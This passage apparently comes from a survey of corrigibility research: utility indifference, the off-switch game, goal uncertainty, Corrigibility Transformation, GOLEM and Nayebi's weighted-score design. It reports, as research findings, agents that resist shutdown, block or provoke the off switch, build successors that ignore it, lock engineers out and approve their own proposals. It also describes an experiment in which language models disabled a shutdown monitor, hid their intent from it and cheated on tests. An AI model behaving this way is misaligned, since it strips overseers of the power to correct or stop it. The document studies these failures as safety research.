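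For systems that can modify themselves in this way, Zhang and colleagues recommend regular outside audits and a human veto over rewrites. In the leaking roof example, people who had seen the wet floor could have vetoed the rewrite that made the robot drive faster, even though the machine had a valid proof in favour of it.

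## Designs meant to accept correction

A human veto over rewrites is useful only while the machine leaves it in place, and a machine with the wrong utility function may have a reason to remove it. Researchers have therefore tried to design agents that would have no reason to resist correction. Most of their designs assume an agent that can calculate the expected utility of each option directly instead of searching for proofs, which avoids the Löbian obstacle.

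### Three agents that choose their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that choose two things at every step: an action, and the utility function they will use from the next step on. Each agent picks the pair with the highest value, where

value = E [ Σ γ^(k−t) · u(h_k) ]

The sum runs over steps k from the present step t onwards, and h_k is everything that has happened up to step k. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agents differ in which function they use for u and in which program they expect will choose their later actions.

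- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function. It expects its present program to go on choosing its actions, even after a rewrite.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its present function, but it expects the successor to choose the actions.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1, the maximum. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a steady reward of r per move is worth 10r, and good play earns 0.5 per move. After installing "always 1", the successor would play any legal move and earn only 0.1 per move by the old function.

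Suppose also that the designers offer a correction because they really wanted the agent to give beginners a close game. The successor could earn 0.4 per move under the corrected function, and the same play would earn 0.2 under the old one. If the agent chooses once and sticks with its choice, the values are as follows.

| Choice | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present function | 5 | 5 | 5 |
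| Install "always 1" | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Install the designers' correction | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent installs the useless function, "always 1". It would reject the correction even if that were the only offer, because the corrected function is harder to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan has a higher value for this agent than installing "always 1". In the worst case, its only remaining aim would be to survive and keep receiving a perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent among all three choices, so it might accept the correction, but it might just as easily damage itself by accident.

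The realistic agent rejects both offers. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best program by its original utility function, every program it changes into will also act optimally by that function. This is stronger than Hibbard's result because it holds however the agent settles ties, whereas Hibbard's agent always keeps its current program in a tie. The theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a successor could still have bad code for an event that never happens.

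A Gödel machine is in effect a realistic agent that also requires a proof, since its target theorem uses the present utility function and takes the successor's behaviour into account. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its goal without proving anything, so the protection comes from judging the future by the present utility function, not from the proof requirement. Changing how the agent judges the future wouldn't help much, because neither the hedonistic nor the ignorant agent favours good corrections over bad ones.

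Designers could instead keep a realistic agent and write its first utility function so that the agent expects no loss of utility from being corrected. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two ways of doing roughly this. One makes the agent indifferent to being shut down or changed, and the other makes it unsure of its own goal.

### Compensation for being switched off

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to do so if it didn't care whether the explosives went off.

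Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turn this idea into a formula. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they study shutdown as the simplest kind of correction. They want a utility function under which an agent

1. shuts down when people press its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to stop them from pressing it,
3. doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to,
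4. builds successors only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The designers start with a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent could use U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does, but this works only if the two cases are worth the same to the agent. Suppose a robot's normal work is worth 100 points and there is a one-half probability that people will press the button. By giving up 1 point, the robot can block the button or break something on purpose so that people almost certainly press it.

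| What the robot does | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 300 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 60 | 200 | 100 |
| Blocks the button | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Provokes people into pressing it | 20 | 300 | 99 |

If shutdown is worth too little, the robot blocks the button. If it is worth too much, the robot causes damage to get itself switched off. A fixed value of 100 would work here, but only until the robot's prospects changed. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. They therefore recalculate the compensation for each action a that the agent might take before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button:

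U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The adjustment f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same utility with or without a press, so it won't give up even a little utility to change the chance of one. After a press, later actions can't change f(a), so the agent maximizes U_S and shuts down.

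The formula fails for successors that the robot creates. Suppose the robot writes the software for a fleet of forklifts, and making them stop when the shutdown button is pressed would lower the robot's score for normal work by 1 point. If they don't stop, U_S subtracts 1,000 points.

| | Forklifts obey | Forklifts ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed: U_N | 99 | 100 |
| Pressed: U_S alone | 0 | −1,000 |
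| Pressed: adjustment f(a) | 99 | 1,100 |
| Pressed: total | 99 | 100 |

The adjustment repays the whole penalty, so the robot leaves out the stop function to save 1 point. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how large the penalty or how small the saving. A Gödel machine with this utility function could likewise remove its own shutdown routine if it proved that doing so would save a little useful time.

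The agent may also control when the button is pressed to raise the value of its plans. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The agent would build the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Because the agent acts as if it were certain that the button will stay unpressed, it might take wild gambles and arrange a shutdown for every outcome except the best.

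Soares and colleagues think that a different way of calculating the expectation might stop this behaviour, but they see the successor problem as harder to fix. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer for an agent. The agent has a reason to protect at least the key parts of this layer. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, though strong enough forces in a hostile universe could break it.

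With utility indifference, people can recover from a mistake in U_N by pressing the button, provided the agent hasn't already removed its shutdown routine. A mistake in U_S is more serious, because after a press the agent judges everything by U_S, and the designers can't rely on it to let them change that function. Soares and colleagues point out how hard U_S is to write for an agent in the middle of constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery immediately may endanger people nearby, but if the agent first takes down what it has built, it may have to keep running for days.

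### A reward for being willing to change

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The designers first give the agent a free way to refuse them, so that it never has to spend effort on blocking them. They then pay the agent for each action as if it had refused, and add a small bonus, δ, if it is in fact willing to accept:

reward for an action = its value if the agent refused updates + δ if the agent accepts them

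In the paper's main example, an agent walks towards a target and must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to a button that disables the requests. Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the detour subtracts 2, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
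| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The best action is now to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown request if one comes. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not it arrives, so it gains nothing by making mistakes on purpose to attract corrections.

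The converted goal is also short-sighted. The agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to rewards from later choices. It can still plan ahead, because the value of an action includes predictions of its long-term results, but it has no reason to protect its goal from future changes. If a Gödel machine instead added up the converted rewards over its whole life, as Schmidhuber's typical utility function does, it would have a reason to protect the converted goal, because its future rewards would depend on keeping it.

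In an encouraging experiment, three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When their instructions gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the converted goal in the instructions, they disabled it 1.0% of the time. The rate at which they tried to hide their intentions from the monitor also fell, from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks. This is by design, because the conversion leaves the original goal alone and relies on people to correct it.

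The method heavily penalizes any action on a known list of ways to create successor agents that resist correction. A complete list would be hard to write, and *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests only a rough short-term substitute, such as actions that train a neural network on a goal of the wrong kind. If the list leaves out some way of building a successor, no penalty applies when the agent uses it. The agent would accept an update that completed the list, but the update wouldn't change existing successors. The agent also accepts any update that comes through the approved channels, even if someone has taken them over.

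### An agent that is unsure what people want

In both of these designs, the agent knows its goal and needs some incentive to let people change it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a reason to want correction. The robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, and treats the person's use of the off switch as evidence about it. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

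Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's true value, they will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a fully rational person than by taking its other options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table shows how this affects the choice to defer when the person sometimes makes mistakes or when asking takes time.

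| | 60% sure the action is good | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Defer to a person who is always right, if asking costs 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |

When the robot is 99% confident, deferring gains only 0.2 points over acting, so a penalty of 0.5 points for asking would make it stop deferring. With that penalty, the robot stops asking once it is more than 97.5% sure. Even without a penalty, a robot that is 99% sure would stop deferring to a person who decides wrongly more than about 2% of the time.

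Sometimes the robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a later version of the game, in which a robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

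The designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would always defer but have little idea which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Their model also leaves out other ways the robot could learn what the person wants. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch first, learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself whether to act.

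An agent's uncertainty about its goal has to be part of a utility function that stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent that learned by replacing its utility function at each step would prefer to become one that doesn't learn. The off-switch robot avoids this because its goal, "maximize this person's utility", stays the same while its beliefs about that utility change. People can therefore redirect the robot without rewriting it, as they can with an agent that gets its reward from humans.

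### When the uncertainty is wrong

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that when a robot and a person each know things the other doesn't, the robot's best strategy can include avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it what people prefer.

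Programming mistakes are a more serious problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points. The number θ depends on what the person wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot doesn't know θ but can learn about it from the person's instructions. However, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus.

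The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. If the person tells it to stop, it treats this as information about θ and carries on. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5 points. The person can gain at most 2 points in the other 95%, so they lose on average whatever instructions they give.

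Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown command.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the person gain on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the command | No |
| Robot has to obey | Shuts down | Yes |
| Robot has to obey, but can avoid the place where the command works | Avoids that place | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correct robot | No |
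| The same, with compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the place costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, with compensation, if avoiding the place gains a little | Avoids that place | No |

Carey uses a simple version of utility indifference for the last two designs. A tiny change in the robot's surroundings determines whether this version works. For example, if the robot could use parts of the shutdown equipment for something else, it would have a small reason to dismantle the equipment.

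The trouble can arise without a typing error. Suppose the designers let the robot consider only two possible goals, fast packing and careful packing, when people want quiet. Like the robot with the backwards sensor, it will eventually settle on whichever goal fits the evidence better. It then has little left to learn from people, so it has little reason to let them switch it off. A far-sighted robot might resist even earlier, because it can predict that it will soon know enough not to need them.

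Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection before the off-switch game existed. They imagined an agent that must maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans, whatever this turns out to require. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Resolving the agent's uncertainty about the facts would not fix the designers' mistake, which is in the formula that determines which facts matter.

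Defenders of goal uncertainty reply that this is an objection to a bad prior (the probabilities the robot starts with). If the prior includes what people really want, then in their view a robot that has learned everything would be right to overrule a mistaken shutdown. They also argue that no robot will learn everything soon, so people may have time to improve the prior as robots become more capable.

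The reply is partly right, but a shutdown button is supposed to work when the designers have made a mistake they didn't foresee. If they could be sure that the prior included the truth, they would hardly need the button. Goal uncertainty helps with mistakes that the prior allows for, including many ordinary misunderstandings. It doesn't help with a mistake in the prior itself or in the rule that connects people's behaviour to their wishes, because the robot would judge a correction to either by the beliefs it already has.

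Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that can override everything else, with code simple enough for people to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior or the reward formula is wrong. The module would still have to be correct, but people can check a few lines of code much more thoroughly than a whole theory of human wishes. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't give a design for one.

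### A separate goal evaluator

Goertzel (2014) describes GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), a system meant to keep its original goals while becoming vastly more intelligent. A goal evaluator, separate from the program that runs the system, scores possible futures. Another component estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each future, and the system switches to a candidate with a better expected score. GOLEM needs only this estimate to switch, not the proof a Gödel machine requires. Goertzel argues informally that GOLEM may preserve its goals.

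If the evaluator is wrong, people can edit it without searching through the program the system keeps replacing. But the evaluator still influences whether they can make that edit. Suppose it counts parcels delivered over the next year, and engineers plan to change it next month so that it also counts breakages. A candidate program that locks the engineers out would deliver more parcels, so the evaluator would rank it above one that allows the change.

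GOLEM scores whole futures, which makes it better at long-term planning but can also reward it for protecting the evaluator from change. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps its standard apart from the code it rewrites, but it has less of this problem because its benchmark measures performance on current programming tasks. An agent's score on those tasks doesn't improve if people can't change the benchmark later.

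*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) considers systems whose goals can change gradually, under the control of higher-level "metagoals". Such a system could move away from a mistaken goal. But a badly written metagoal would steer the changes in the wrong direction, and the designers would have to find some way to correct the metagoal.

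### Five scores in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a design with mathematical guarantees. The agent adds up five scores, weighted so that obedience and safety take priority over the task. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and the designers choose the following weights.

| Score | What it rewards or penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
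| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 100 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | 80 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 60 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing what could still be achieved afterwards | 50 |
| Task | The ordinary usefulness of the work | 1 |

Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which loses the agent 200 points. This is more than the most it could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task (120 + 50 + 20 = 190), so the weights meet Nayebi's condition and the agent waits for approval, however useful it expects the action to be. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best strategy is to wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth, keep side effects to a minimum and only then be as useful as possible.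 If the agent must learn the scores from data, its chance of breaking one of these rules grows in proportion to its errors.

Nayebi's agent asks even when it is certain, because it gets points for asking as well as for what it learns. This removes the weakness of the off-switch robot, which stops asking once it is sure enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has a similar aim and treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

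An agent that always asks people for guidance depends on the quality of their answers. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. Nayebi can guarantee a benefit from a single decision only by assuming a vigilant person who switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests that this would be better than letting it act.

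The guarantee for many decisions in a row depends on much stronger assumptions. Nayebi's theorem requires the safety margins between the weights to be larger than anything the agent could gain or lose later. Increasing the weights doesn't help, because later rewards include the same large weights. The theorem's conditions imply that a reward must lose more than eight-ninths of its value with each step of delay, or more than 98% with the weights in the table. Like the converted goal in *Corrigibility Transformation*, the guarantee therefore applies only to an agent that cares about almost nothing beyond its next choice. The theorem's claim that people will benefit over many steps requires even more, that the task's lowest expected score equal its highest possible score.

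Nayebi assumes that every agent the first one creates inherits the five scores exactly, and that the designers hard-wire the scores so that the agent can't alter them. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, so it wouldn't meet the second assumption unless its designers kept the scores in hardware or on another computer. Nayebi also considers an attacker who changes the agent, and proves that, much as with automatic gates, no procedure can always determine whether an altered agent will ever misbehave. But it is feasible to check the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

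If the task score rewards the wrong work, people can refuse approval, switch the agent off and rewrite the score. A mistake in the deference score is much harder to fix. If the designers define approval as a certain signal, the agent might find a way to send that signal itself, like the warehouse robot with its button. It could then approve its own proposals and still get the full deference score.
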